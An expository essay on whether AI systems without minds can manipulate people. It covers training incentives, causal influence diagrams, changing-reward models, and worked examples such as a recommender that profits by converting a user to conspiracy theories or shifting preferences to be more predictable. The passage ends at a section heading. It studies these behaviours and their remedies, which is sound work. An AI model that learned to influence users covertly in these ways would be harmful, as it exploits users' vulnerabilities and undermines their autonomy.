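# Manipulative intent in AI systems without mental states: accounts based on training incentives

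## Manipulation, intention and systems that may have no mind

Manipulation is a kind of influence on a person that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, but most think that a manipulator must in some sense intend to affect the other person. Software that selects content is a hard case for that view. For example, a video feed might adjust its selection to whatever keeps each user watching. One user finds footage of political violence repellent but hard to look away from. Over some weeks the feed fills with such footage, and she spends her evenings watching it. No engineer planned this, and the feed may have no thoughts, and so nothing that most people would call an intention. This leaves open who, if anyone, intends the influence on her, and whether anything has manipulated her if nobody does.

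*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University post by the same philosophers as the paper *Manipulative Machines*, describes a hypothetical case of this sort. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest in a video by how long a user spends on it before scrolling on, and interest in an advertisement by how often people click on it. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that urge insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others feel disgust but keep watching, and both groups score well on both measures. The engineer had expected only to direct people to things they already liked.

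### How training produces an effect nobody planned

The feed is a recommender system, software that chooses which items from a large stock to show a given user. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what to show in each situation (this user, with this history, at this hour). Engineers rarely write the whole policy by hand. Instead, they pick a *training objective*, a quantity that an automatic procedure raises or lowers by making many small changes to the system's internal settings. The quantity is called a *reward* if training raises it and a *loss* if training lowers it. In the Instagram case, the reward would be some mixture of seconds watched and advertisements clicked.

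In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives rewards, and the training procedure makes the actions that earned more reward more likely in future. Suppose the reward is viewing time, and a calm video holds a certain kind of user for two minutes on average while an alarming one holds her for five. The system tries each from time to time, and the procedure shifts its policy towards the alarming one. Nobody has to know why alarm works, or even that alarm is what the successful videos have in common. Engineers can also set the procedure to raise the total reward over weeks, so the system may learn to show a video that brings little reward today if it makes the user come back tomorrow. Developers train chatbots in a related way, with a reward that reflects whether people approved of the replies.

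None of this vocabulary implies a mind. A reward is a number, and a system can receive one without enjoying or wanting anything. The same is true of *incentive*, a word used heavily in the accounts based on training. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say there is an incentive for a behaviour if it would increase the reward, or decrease the loss, that the system receives in training. A system may therefore have an incentive for a behaviour that it never learns.

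### Between argument and force

Whether the feed manipulates its user depends on what manipulation is, and manipulation is usually explained by contrast with rational persuasion and coercion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse the beliefs they end up with. Coercion works on a person's options. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, defines it as reducing the target's acceptable choices to one. Someone robbed at gunpoint can still reason perfectly well, and she concludes that she should hand over her wallet. Many kinds of influence fall between persuasion and coercion, including guilt trips, nagging, charm, exaggeration and playing on fears. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,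 lists ten such tactics and discusses whether everything between persuasion and coercion counts as manipulation. People who dress up for a job interview hope to impress by means that give the interviewer little rational basis for any conclusion about them, yet it would be odd to accuse them of manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body raise the same doubt. Theorists therefore need a further criterion for manipulation, and many of them include the influencer's intention in it.

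### What the influencer has to intend

The *intention condition* is the claim that an influence is manipulation only if the influencer intends, consciously or not, to affect the other person. One argument for it comes from cases of accidental influence. The Cardiff University post describes Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a partner with whom he used to drink. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like her, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. Seeing the stranger has affected his desires while bypassing his reasoning, but the stranger has not manipulated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who takes advantage of the crowding to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Intention seems to matter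 even where some unintended influence is unavoidable.

Current AI research still defines manipulation as intentional. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, defines it as influence that works by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason, even though the paper evaluates language models, which may have no intentions.

Authors differ a good deal on how much the condition demands. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A fuller formulation that Carroll and colleagues quote requires the influence to be intentional as well as covert, so influence that merely happens to escape notice does not count. Critics have mostly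 objected to the covertness requirement, because nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips look like plain cases of manipulation but are hard for their targets to miss. That objection, if it succeeds, does not affect the requirement of intention.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes the manipulator's intention more specifically. He holds that there are ideals for people's beliefs, desires and emotions. Ideally, beliefs are true and people attend to the relevant ones, desires match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions fit the situation. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone away from these ideals, as the influencer believes they apply to her. Noggle defines the ideals by the influencer's beliefs partly because lying works the same way, in that a person who sincerely says something false does not lie. He accepts that a sincere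 racist who stirs up racial fear therefore does not manipulate anyone, though he adds that what the racist does might be worse than manipulation. The same technique can also be manipulative or not, depending on the speaker's aim. Describing a famine in vivid detail is moral persuasion if the speaker wants the listener to give the suffering its proper weight, but manipulation if the speaker wants to distract her from something that matters more.

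Pressure tactics, such as nagging, fit less easily under the idea of leading someone astray. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that manipulative pressure succeeds only when the target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. Because acting akratically and holding a false belief are both mistakes, Noggle defines manipulation in general as "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake". This definition still requires someone to make the attempt.

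This version depends heavily on the manipulator's mental states. Noggle wrote in 1996 that to tell whether Smith manipulates Jones into anger, one must know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what Smith expects his words to do. He thought this was very hard to find out even about people. A feed that maximises watch time poses a further problem, because nothing in its reward represents what the user ought to believe or feel. One can say that the feed led the user astray, but it is hard to find anything in it that could count as its view of what she should have believed or felt instead.

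Marcia Baron, another philosopher, requires less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a manipulator need only aim to get the other person to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about how to achieve this. The manipulator need not be aware of this intention. Kate Manne illustrates this with a character named Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she feels, neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne tells the story so that this is plausibly their purpose, although Joan does not consciously intend it. According to the Cardiff University post, most philosophers working on the topic think that a manipulator intends, consciously or unconsciously, to get the target to do something, and shows insufficient concern for the target as an agent.

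Baron's version handles some cases that stricter ones get wrong, such as small children, who can behave manipulatively long before they are capable of elaborate schemes. It helps less with the feed, because dropping the requirement of awareness does not show that something without a psychology could meet the condition. Joan's intention is unconscious, but it is still a fact about her psychology that a perceptive relative could work out.

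### Tools and candidate manipulators

Many cases of manipulation involving AI raise no such puzzle, because a person supplies the intention. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write affectionate messages to a lonely widower, the fraudster is the manipulator and the chatbot is an instrument, much as a forged letter would be. The section on manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals mainly with this kind of misuse. Carroll and colleagues instead ask about systems that behave manipulatively without any explicit human intent. In those cases the candidate manipulator is the system itself, so the question of intention is about the system rather than a user or designer.

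In practice, some cases fall between these two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's content, notifications and layout and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The operator intends the votes, but she has not chosen the means and may never learn what they were. On Baron's version, she plausibly manipulates the voters through the algorithm if she did not care how it got results, but on Noggle's version she does not, at least if she sincerely thinks her candidate is the best one and did not want anybody to be misled or worn down.

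Other cases involve even less human intention. Web designers often run A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compare the results. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) points out that software can run the whole process and install the winning version on its own. A designer who wanted only a good website may then end up with one that exploits its visitors. She may have been careless not to check, but carelessness about a side effect is quite different from the combination that Baron describes, in which the person at least aims to get someone to do something.

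Calling the system the manipulator would not absolve the people who built it. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, whatever one says about the systems' intent.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty can now take the form of an inconsistent triad, three claims of which any two rule out the third:

1. Manipulation requires intent.
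2. Intent requires mental states.
3. Some systems without mental states manipulate.

The examples of Daniel and the stranger support the first claim. The second is close to the ordinary meaning of "intention", since intending something requires at least an aim and some idea of how to reach it. The feed, the Instagram algorithm and the automated A/B test support the third. The triad does not depend on any view about which AI systems, if any, have minds. Someone convinced that advanced chatbots have beliefs and goals can easily say that a chatbot intends something, but she still has to account for the A/B test.

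Accounts based on function give up the first claim. On these accounts, an influence counts as manipulation when its effect on people helps explain why it exists. The Cardiff University post uses this test to distinguish the algorithm from Daniel's stranger. The "indifference view" in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* also replaces human intention with a function.

Others give up the third claim. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one, and that manipulation is therefore the wrong concept for what troubles people about such influence. Similarly, on accounts that consider only designers' purposes, the manipulator, if there is one, is a person, and the system is a tool. Some philosophers allow that machines manipulate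 in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". All these positions largely preserve the ordinary usage of "intend" and "manipulate", but they have difficulty with the case of the user and her evenings of violent footage. If a human editor had picked the same videos in order to exploit her fascination, most people would say that he manipulated her, even though her experience would have been the same.

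Accounts based on rational agency are harder to classify. On these accounts, a system counts as having beliefs and desires when attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. If those beliefs and desires are real mental states, then a feed that passes this test has a modest kind of mind and cannot serve as an example for the third claim. If they are only a convenient description, then the account allows intent without mental states, which contradicts the second claim.

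The proposals that locate intent in training reject the second claim. Carroll and colleagues want a notion of intent that picks out systems which reliably act on their incentives to influence people, rather than once by chance, and they say that attributing intent to a system implies nothing about its mind or moral status. This notion keeps the contrast between accident and pattern that was the point of Daniel's story, but it drops what Noggle thought crucial in 1996, the manipulator's "insincere, conniving intention". How serious that loss is depends on what the intention condition was for. A reliable response to training incentives might be enough to separate systematic influence from coincidence. But if the condition is meant to identify a fault in the influencer's attitude, a feed without attitudes cannot have that fault, however reliably it holds its users.

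## When training rewards influence over people

Attributing intent to a system on the basis of its training first requires showing that training rewarded the influence. By the informal definition of an incentive, a feed whose reward is viewing time has an incentive to show alarming videos if they keep people watching longer, but it may or may not have an incentive to change anyone. A user may watch for longer because she always found such footage hard to leave, or because weeks of it have made her more anxious and more inclined to watch. Her viewing time could be the same in both cases, but the reward depends on a change the feed caused in her only in the second.

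Researchers have defined this distinction precisely in two main ways. One is to draw the causal paths from the system's choices to its reward and check whether any pass through the user's preferences or beliefs. The other is to compare how the user changes under the highest-scoring policy with how she would have changed if the system had done nothing. The two methods produce the same result in many cases, but not all.

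### A causal diagram of a recommender

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for the quantities that training raises, and structure nodes for whatever else matters in the environment. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second. If the second is a decision node, the arrow means the system has the information in the first node when it chooses.

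Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use them to infer, from the structure of a training setup, what a system in that setup has an incentive to observe or control.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, build a diagram of this kind for a media platform in two stages. The first stage has three nodes, which repeat at every time step. The *state* is the platform's record of the user's recent behaviour, such as how many articles in each category she clicked on in the last hour, six hours and day. The *decision* is which article to recommend next, based on the state alone. The *reward* depends on the states before and after the recommendation, which together show whether she clicked.

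This diagram can't explain why two users with identical records might respond differently to the same recommendation. In a thought experiment, Alice and Bob are students who have just joined the platform. Each has received the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, so the platform's records of the two are identical. But Alice clicked because politics interests her, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos, so Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics if the platform recommends one next.

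The second stage therefore adds a node for the user's preferences, which the system never observes directly. One new arrow runs from her present preferences to the next state, because what she likes affects what she clicks on. Another runs from the recommendation to her later preferences, because what people read can change what interests them. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not model how this change happens, only that a recommendation may cause it.

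The finished diagram contains two kinds of route from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → changed preferences → later click → later reward

A system that recommends articles and is rewarded for clicks can earn that reward in two ways. It can find articles that suit the user as she is, which is what designers want, or its recommendations can change her into someone who clicks more, or more predictably. A click counts the same either way, so no one can tell from the reward alone how the system earned it.

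### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal condition for when a route of the second kind matters. Call the system's decision D, the variable of interest X (here, the user's opinions) and the total utility U. Write pa_D for the information that the system has when it decides. Now imagine that X responds as though the system had made some other decision d, while everything else follows from the decision that it actually made. U_{X_d} is the utility in that imagined situation. An *instrumental control incentive* on X exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a difference in expected utility:

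E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D]

For example, suppose a recommender must choose between a political post and an apolitical one. The user has a 60 per cent chance of clicking on the political post, partly because it angers her and anger makes her more likely to click. She has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on the apolitical post, so the optimal policy shows the political one. Now suppose she saw the political post but held the calmer opinions she would have had after seeing the apolitical one, and that her chance of clicking fell to 40 per cent. Because the change in her opinions changes the chance of a click, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. If her anger did not affect her clicking, the chance would have stayed at 60 per cent and there would be no such incentive.

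The incentive is called "instrumental" because control of X is a means to utility, so the definition leaves out side effects. A feed might make its users sleep badly under every optimal policy, but if tiredness doesn't affect how much they watch, there is no instrumental control incentive on their sleep. Whether the incentive exists depends on the decision problem posed by training, so the system doesn't have to represent the user's opinions or predict how they will change.

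The numbers needed to calculate these expectations are usually unavailable, but Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that needs only the diagram, for problems with a single decision. It can also apply to a feed that makes many recommendations, if the choice of the whole policy is treated as a single decision. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The path from recommendation through changed preferences to later reward meets this condition.

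Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that the incentive is possible. A diagram specifies which variables affect which others, but not how strongly or in what direction, so many different sets of numbers fit it. The theorem guarantees that at least one of these sets produces the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The user's preferences may be so settled that no article changes them, or they may change without affecting how often she clicks. As Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023, a system whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change them, because change is impossible or not worth the effort. The test is more informative when it finds no path, since the incentive is then absent whatever the numbers are. However, it cannot rank incentives by strength or show in which direction a system would gain by pushing someone.

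Kasirzadeh and Evans add a condition that specifies the direction of the influence. On their account, a system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences in a particular way if the diagram has the path and that change would raise the expected reward. They call the manipulation of users "learnable", which leaves open whether any given system learns it.

The diagram also suggests a remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with predictions from a separate model of the user's preferences. Changes in the user's opinions would then not affect the reward, so the path through her opinions disappears. The path through predicted clicks remains, so the system still has an incentive to choose posts that suit her. The proposal works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before the recommendations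 influenced her. A model trained on people's behaviour after a long run of recommendations would already reflect their effects, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict clicks on each post as if the platform had offered that post alone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that this is a quick fix. Someone may become interested in politics for reasons of her own, and a recommender that relied on an old model of her would keep withholding political articles. To update the model safely, the platform would have to distinguish changes the feed caused in her from changes that happened independently, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem.

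### When the person's own evaluations change

The second approach starts from the problem of which preferences a system should satisfy if it can change them. Standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov decision process*, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and one fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend this to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, which adds a set of cognitive states, each with its own reward function. A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change her cognitive state, so she may value an action highly at one time and not at all later.

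Because the person now has several reward functions, a designer has to decide which of them to apply at each step. In recommenders based on reinforcement learning, this choice is implicit. A system that maximises total clicks in effect maximises the sum of the user's evaluations, each made in her cognitive state at the time of the click. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective.

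They define influence by comparison with a policy of inaction, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive states would then follow some natural course, or a range of possible courses with different probabilities. An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal for the objective leads to a different distribution over those courses:

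P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

Here θ_0 is the person's cognitive state at the start, H is the *horizon* (the number of steps over which the objective adds up reward), π* is any optimal policy and π_noop is the inaction policy. Inaction is hard to define for a feed, since it could mean showing random videos, showing the newest ones first or having no platform at all.

The main example in the 2024 paper concerns a man called Bob (not the student above) and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. Bob as he was would not want to see such material even if he later came to believe it, whereas the converted Bob would want to see it always. The rewards are as follows:

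| Bob's outlook at the time | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts with his original outlook, so the first conspiracy theory costs the system 100. It also converts him, and each later one then brings 100. The totals under the real-time objective depend on how many steps the system has:

| Horizon | Never shows them | Always shows them |
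|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Over one or two steps, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. Over three or more, it is to convert him at once and keep him converted, since waiting leaves fewer steps that earn the higher reward. The objective therefore creates an incentive for influence. A larger penalty on the first step would not remove this incentive, but conversion would need more steps to become the best policy. If Bob's initial objection were worth −1,000 instead of −100, it would take thirteen or more steps.

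One might object that converting Bob is justified, since his own evaluations add up to more that way. Carroll and colleagues reply that the sum makes sense only if the two Bobs' scores are comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. They also consider a critic who thinks the original Bob's objection should grow with the number of steps ahead, so that converting him never gives a higher total. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the process would have no end. Identifying an incentive doesn't require settling this dispute, because training adds up the scores it receives whether or not the addition is justified.

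The incentive also depends on the objective. If the system's score comes from Bob's evaluation of the whole interaction in his final state, conversion is optimal even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob gives the first conspiracy theory 100 and the unconverted Bob gives inaction only 10. If the score comes from his initial state instead, doing nothing is best at every horizon. An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit counts against using the initial state as a general solution. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that maximises reward by Derek's initial standards will encourage him to write, and once he is a poet he comes to dislike the life. The best policy therefore changes his evaluations, even though the assistant gains nothing from the change itself because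 his later evaluations never enter the score.

The difference between incentives for influence and instrumental control incentives is clearer when an objective rewards a system only for acting at random. If random actions change people, every optimal policy changes them, so the objective creates an incentive for influence in the 2024 sense. But it creates no instrumental control incentive, because the changes don't contribute to the reward.

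Conversely, a system can have an instrumental control incentive without an incentive for influence. When the system has only two steps, its best plan leaves Bob as he would have been anyway, so there is no incentive for influence. But Bob's outlook still affects the score. If he had somehow become a conspiracy theorist while the system did nothing, the second step would have brought −100 instead of 10, and the total would have been −90 instead of 20. That difference satisfies the condition for an instrumental control incentive. Here the reward favours keeping Bob's outlook the same.

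The first definition looks like the better starting point for an account of intent. People ordinarily distinguish between what someone does to get a result and what merely happens along the way, and the concept of an instrumental control incentive captures a similar distinction. The definition would need a condition like Kasirzadeh and Evans's to exclude cases where the reward favours leaving the person alone. Carroll and colleagues, who had a different purpose, adopted the broader definition because they doubted the common assumption that side effects on people are less harmful than effects that training directly rewards.

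### Long and short horizons

Bob's case might suggest that short horizons are safe. Some influence takes many steps, and a system cannot learn it in training if the horizon is too short. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues gave the example of addiction, which no recommender can cause in a single step. A longer horizon lets a system learn this kind of influence, and it can also make worthwhile some influence that was already possible.

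The 2024 paper proves a general result of the second sort under the real-time objective, for cases with two cognitive states where nothing happens by chance and the person cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, then some horizon is long enough to create an incentive for influence. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because inaction restores his original outlook, but the same logic applies, since over a long enough period 100 per step outweighs 10 per step plus any fixed initial loss.

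Clickbait, by contrast, is rewarded when the horizon is short. A sensational headline gets a click now but disappoints the reader, who then trusts the recommendations less and clicks less in future. A recommender with a horizon of one step has an incentive to use clickbait because its objective excludes those later losses. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, a system that plans afresh at every step does better with ordinary news if its horizon is two or more steps. If the interaction has a fixed end, however, clickbait becomes the best choice again at the last step, when there are no later clicks to lose.

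Real platforms have faced this trade-off. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly in order to reduce clickbait, and the approach worked. They warn that the same adjustment could make a different influence profitable, such as gradually getting people into the habit of compulsive use. Whether recommenders in use have learned any harmful long-term strategy of this kind was still an open question in 2024. (Kasirzadeh and Evans, among others, have looked for such strategies in simulations.)

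Lengthening the horizon can create an incentive for one kind of influence and then remove it. In one example from the 2024 paper, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction totals 5. Over six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to fifteen steps, where it leads by 19 to 15. At sixteen steps it falls behind, 15 to 16, and it stays behind at all longer horizons. The paper also contains a contrived case in which the incentive for influence exists at every odd horizon and at no even one. So a designer cannot remove all incentives for influence by choosing the right horizon, and an engineer who reports that a feed "only looks one step ahead" has not shown that it has no such incentive.

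### Data, retraining and the choice of diagram

The formal definitions work best for a system that acts on people during training and is rewarded based on their responses. They fit other kinds of training less well. Language models, for example, first learn to predict text, much of it from the internet. Novels and online conversations contain a good deal of manipulation, and a model that predicts such passages accurately has a lower loss than one that does not. Under the informal definition, the model therefore has an incentive to produce manipulative language. But nobody responds to its predictions at this stage, so training rewards manipulative text without rewarding influence on people. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that an analysis of incentives has to consider the whole training setup, including the data, and not just the objective. An account of intent that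 requires training to have rewarded the influence itself will miss manipulation a model learned by imitation.

Retraining causes a related problem. Suppose a company trains its feed to predict only the next click. Every few months it trains several new versions, tests them and keeps the one that brings the most users back. A diagram of any single training run would show a horizon of one step and no path through changed preferences. But the selection among versions depends on what users do over months, so it could favour a version that makes them dependent on the feed. Carroll and colleagues made this point about systems that use no reinforcement learning, which repeated training and tuning might still push towards whatever long-term strategies raise profits most. Whether the feed has an incentive to influence users then depends on whether the company's choices count as part of its training.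 Excluding them seems artificial, since they determine which version reaches users, but if they are included, the training objective is no longer just what the engineers wrote down.

The result of the graphical test depends on who draws the diagram, even for a single training run. The first-stage diagram by Kasirzadeh and Evans represents the same software as the second, but it has no node for preferences and so no path through them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, which they say often follow from how designers set up a system and its objective. The arrow from clicks to reward does follow from the design, because engineers put it there, but the arrow from articles to preferences depends on human psychology.

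There are similar doubts about the nodes. The 2023 paper on manipulation notes that a person's preferences are often hard to separate from her beliefs, and that a system's internal categories may not match either. For example, an accurate news article about a flood may make someone want to read more about floods. One analyst could draw this as a change in her preferences, and another as a change in her beliefs that leaves her preference for relevant news the same. Dynamic Reward models avoid the choice by putting everything into the cognitive state, but they then risk treating trivial changes as influence. For example, a user who has eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues themselves think it debatable whether her reward function has changed.

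### The mathematics tutor

Correctly identifying a system's incentive to influence someone does not settle whether the system manipulates them. Consider a reinforcement learning tutor that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises and receives a reward when her results improve. The exercises change what she believes about mathematics, and those changes raise her later scores. This path from exercise through changed beliefs to reward has the same structure as the troubling path in the recommender. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that such a tutor is designed to have an incentive to influence the student's beliefs and would be useless if it did not act on it. They raised this example against proposals that classify all intentional influence by such systems as manipulation.

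The 2024 paper makes a similar point with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she does not want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her rewards are the same as Bob's: 10 and −100 while she is tired, −100 and 100 once she is energised. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of Bob's conversion, although others would call the nudge paternalistic and say the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, no rule that considers only their structure and rewards can permit one influence and forbid the other.

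An incentive to influence someone is therefore compatible with both teaching and manipulation. An account based on training still has to explain how the student's case differs from Bob's, and the difference may lie outside the training. For instance, the student may have asked for the lessons. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a user could likewise ask a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics, and she would then have consented to the influence that the diagram marks as an incentive.

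## Acting as if in pursuit of an incentive

The mathematics tutor has an incentive to change its student, and a feed that earns more from a user once she is anxious has an incentive to make her anxious. Carroll and colleagues require more than such an incentive for a system to count as manipulative. In the preprint of their 2023 paper, they call a system manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person, or another agent, intentionally and covertly.

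The preprint's abstract lists four factors on which notions of manipulation depend: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The definition uses the first three but not harm. The published version treats the four factors as separate axes along which definitions can differ, and emphasizes these axes more than any single definition. People can therefore use the scheme whether or not they think manipulation must harm its target.

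"Pursuing an incentive" is an odd phrase, because an incentive here is a fact about training, which a system can't pursue. It most naturally means that the system behaves like one that learned to change people because doing so earned reward in training. The words "as if" extend the definition to untrained systems. A program written by hand has no reward and so no incentive, but it may treat people exactly as a trained system would.

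Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, used this definition to clarify what the draft Act meant by "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They quote the original paper's account of covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Under this condition, the mathematics tutor should not count as manipulative, since the student knows that it is trying to teach her. But she probably doesn't know why it set fractions before decimals, so on a strict reading its influence is covert. A harm condition would exclude the tutor more reliably, but it would also exclude cases where someone is manipulated for her own good.

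### Why an incentive is not enough

A system can have an incentive that it never learns to act on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines this possibility in recommenders scored on how accurately they predict clicks. A recommender can raise this score by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive may stay hidden for a long time, until a change in the learning algorithm or training regime reveals it. In the paper's simple tests, a learner could do better by influencing its own future data, and it fails if it does so.

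The paper compares differently trained learners on a simulated recommendation task. Population-based training runs many copies of a system in parallel and replaces weaker copies with variants of stronger ones. Recommenders trained this way shifted their users' interests earlier, faster and further, and they changed users more even when they performed no better. The incentive alone is therefore not enough to predict how a system will treat people.

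A system can also influence someone without having learned to. A reinforcement learning system has to try actions whose results it cannot yet estimate. Suppose a new recommender picks adverts at random for its first few hours and happens to show a betting advert to a recovering gambler, who places a bet. The advert harmed him, and the recommender received a reward for it, but nothing in its policy yet favoured betting adverts or people with his weakness. The case resembles that of the stranger who happened to look like Daniel's former partner.

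Carroll and colleagues use intent to exclude accidents of this kind. If the recommender then shows betting adverts mainly to people who have trouble resisting them, its behaviour is systematic, and on their account it may count as intentional. But regularity can't be enough, because a feed may reliably make its users sleep badly without gaining anything from their tiredness. The pattern also has to look like one that exists *in order to* bring about the change, which is harder to infer from behaviour than regularity is.

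### What "can be understood as" planning requires

Under the paper's definition, as Franklin and colleagues quote it, a system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a fully behavioural lens, meaning that the computation behind the behaviour does not matter.

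How much the definition covers depends on how "can be" is read. People can understand a thermostat as planning to keep the room warm, and even a river as looking for the sea, so on a loose reading nearly everything has intent. A strict reading, on which the system must contain a process that really reasons, brings back something close to the mental states that the definition was supposed to do without. The behavioural lens suits a reading between these two, on which a description in terms of planning has to predict what the system does across many situations, including new ones. An ascription of intent in this sense could turn out false. For example, a feed that shows alarming videos just as often to people who switch off at the sight of them isn't behaving as if it plans to keep people watching.

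Franklin and colleagues try to make the phrase more precise with four conditions from earlier work. A system aims at an outcome through an action if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome when it occurs, predicts that the action will lead to the outcome, and gains from the outcome. The feed plausibly meets all four conditions for the outcome "she watches another video", but only the first and last for "she becomes more anxious". Kasirzadeh and Evans note that designers of recommenders usually try to model only users' recorded behaviour, not their preferences, so the feed has no way to recognise or predict a change in her. Under these conditions, the feed intends her to keep watching but does not intend to make her anxious, even though her anxiety is what makes the case look like manipulation.

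The original wording is more permissive here. If the feed reliably acts as though it were predicting her anxiety, we can understand it as planning for her anxiety, even though it predicts only minutes of viewing. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is over whether this is a strength of the behavioural approach or a misuse of the word "intent".

### Benefit instead of intent

An earlier proposal does without intent. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, consider systems that act only by producing text. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, provided that the response has one of these causes:

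- the communication bypassed her rational deliberation
- she adopted a faulty mental state
- she was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her for not complying

Benefit here means a higher reward, a lower loss, or success at an objective inferred from the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. That inferred objective may differ from the training objective. Kenton and colleagues take the idea from the biology of animal signals, where a benefit to the signaller distinguishes deception from error. They think it works better for machines than for animals, because engineers can look up the objective they wrote, while biologists have to estimate evolutionary fitness.

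They leave intent out mainly because it is hard to ascribe to existing systems. They also cite Marcia Baron's view that manipulators need not be aware of their intention. But Baron still requires an aim, so her view does not support leaving intent out entirely.

The benefit condition is meant to pick out systematic manipulation that the objective encourages and to exclude errors, but it does not exclude errors that happen to benefit the system. The betting advert is an example, if we apply the same conditions to a recommender, because it bypassed the gambler's deliberation and his response earned a reward. The two definitions also differ over failed attempts. A chatbot that tries one guilt trip after another on a user who ignores them all gets no benefit, so it has not manipulated her on Kenton and colleagues' definition. It can still be manipulative on the as-if definition, because it acts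 as if it were pursuing the change.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad. It covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and it may cover jokes and stories with plot twists, which work by briefly making people believe something false. For safety purposes, they would rather know about all such behaviour and then decide which of it is acceptable. This is sensible for a monitoring team, but it makes "manipulative" a much weaker criticism than in ordinary speech.

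### Training the same system in a different world

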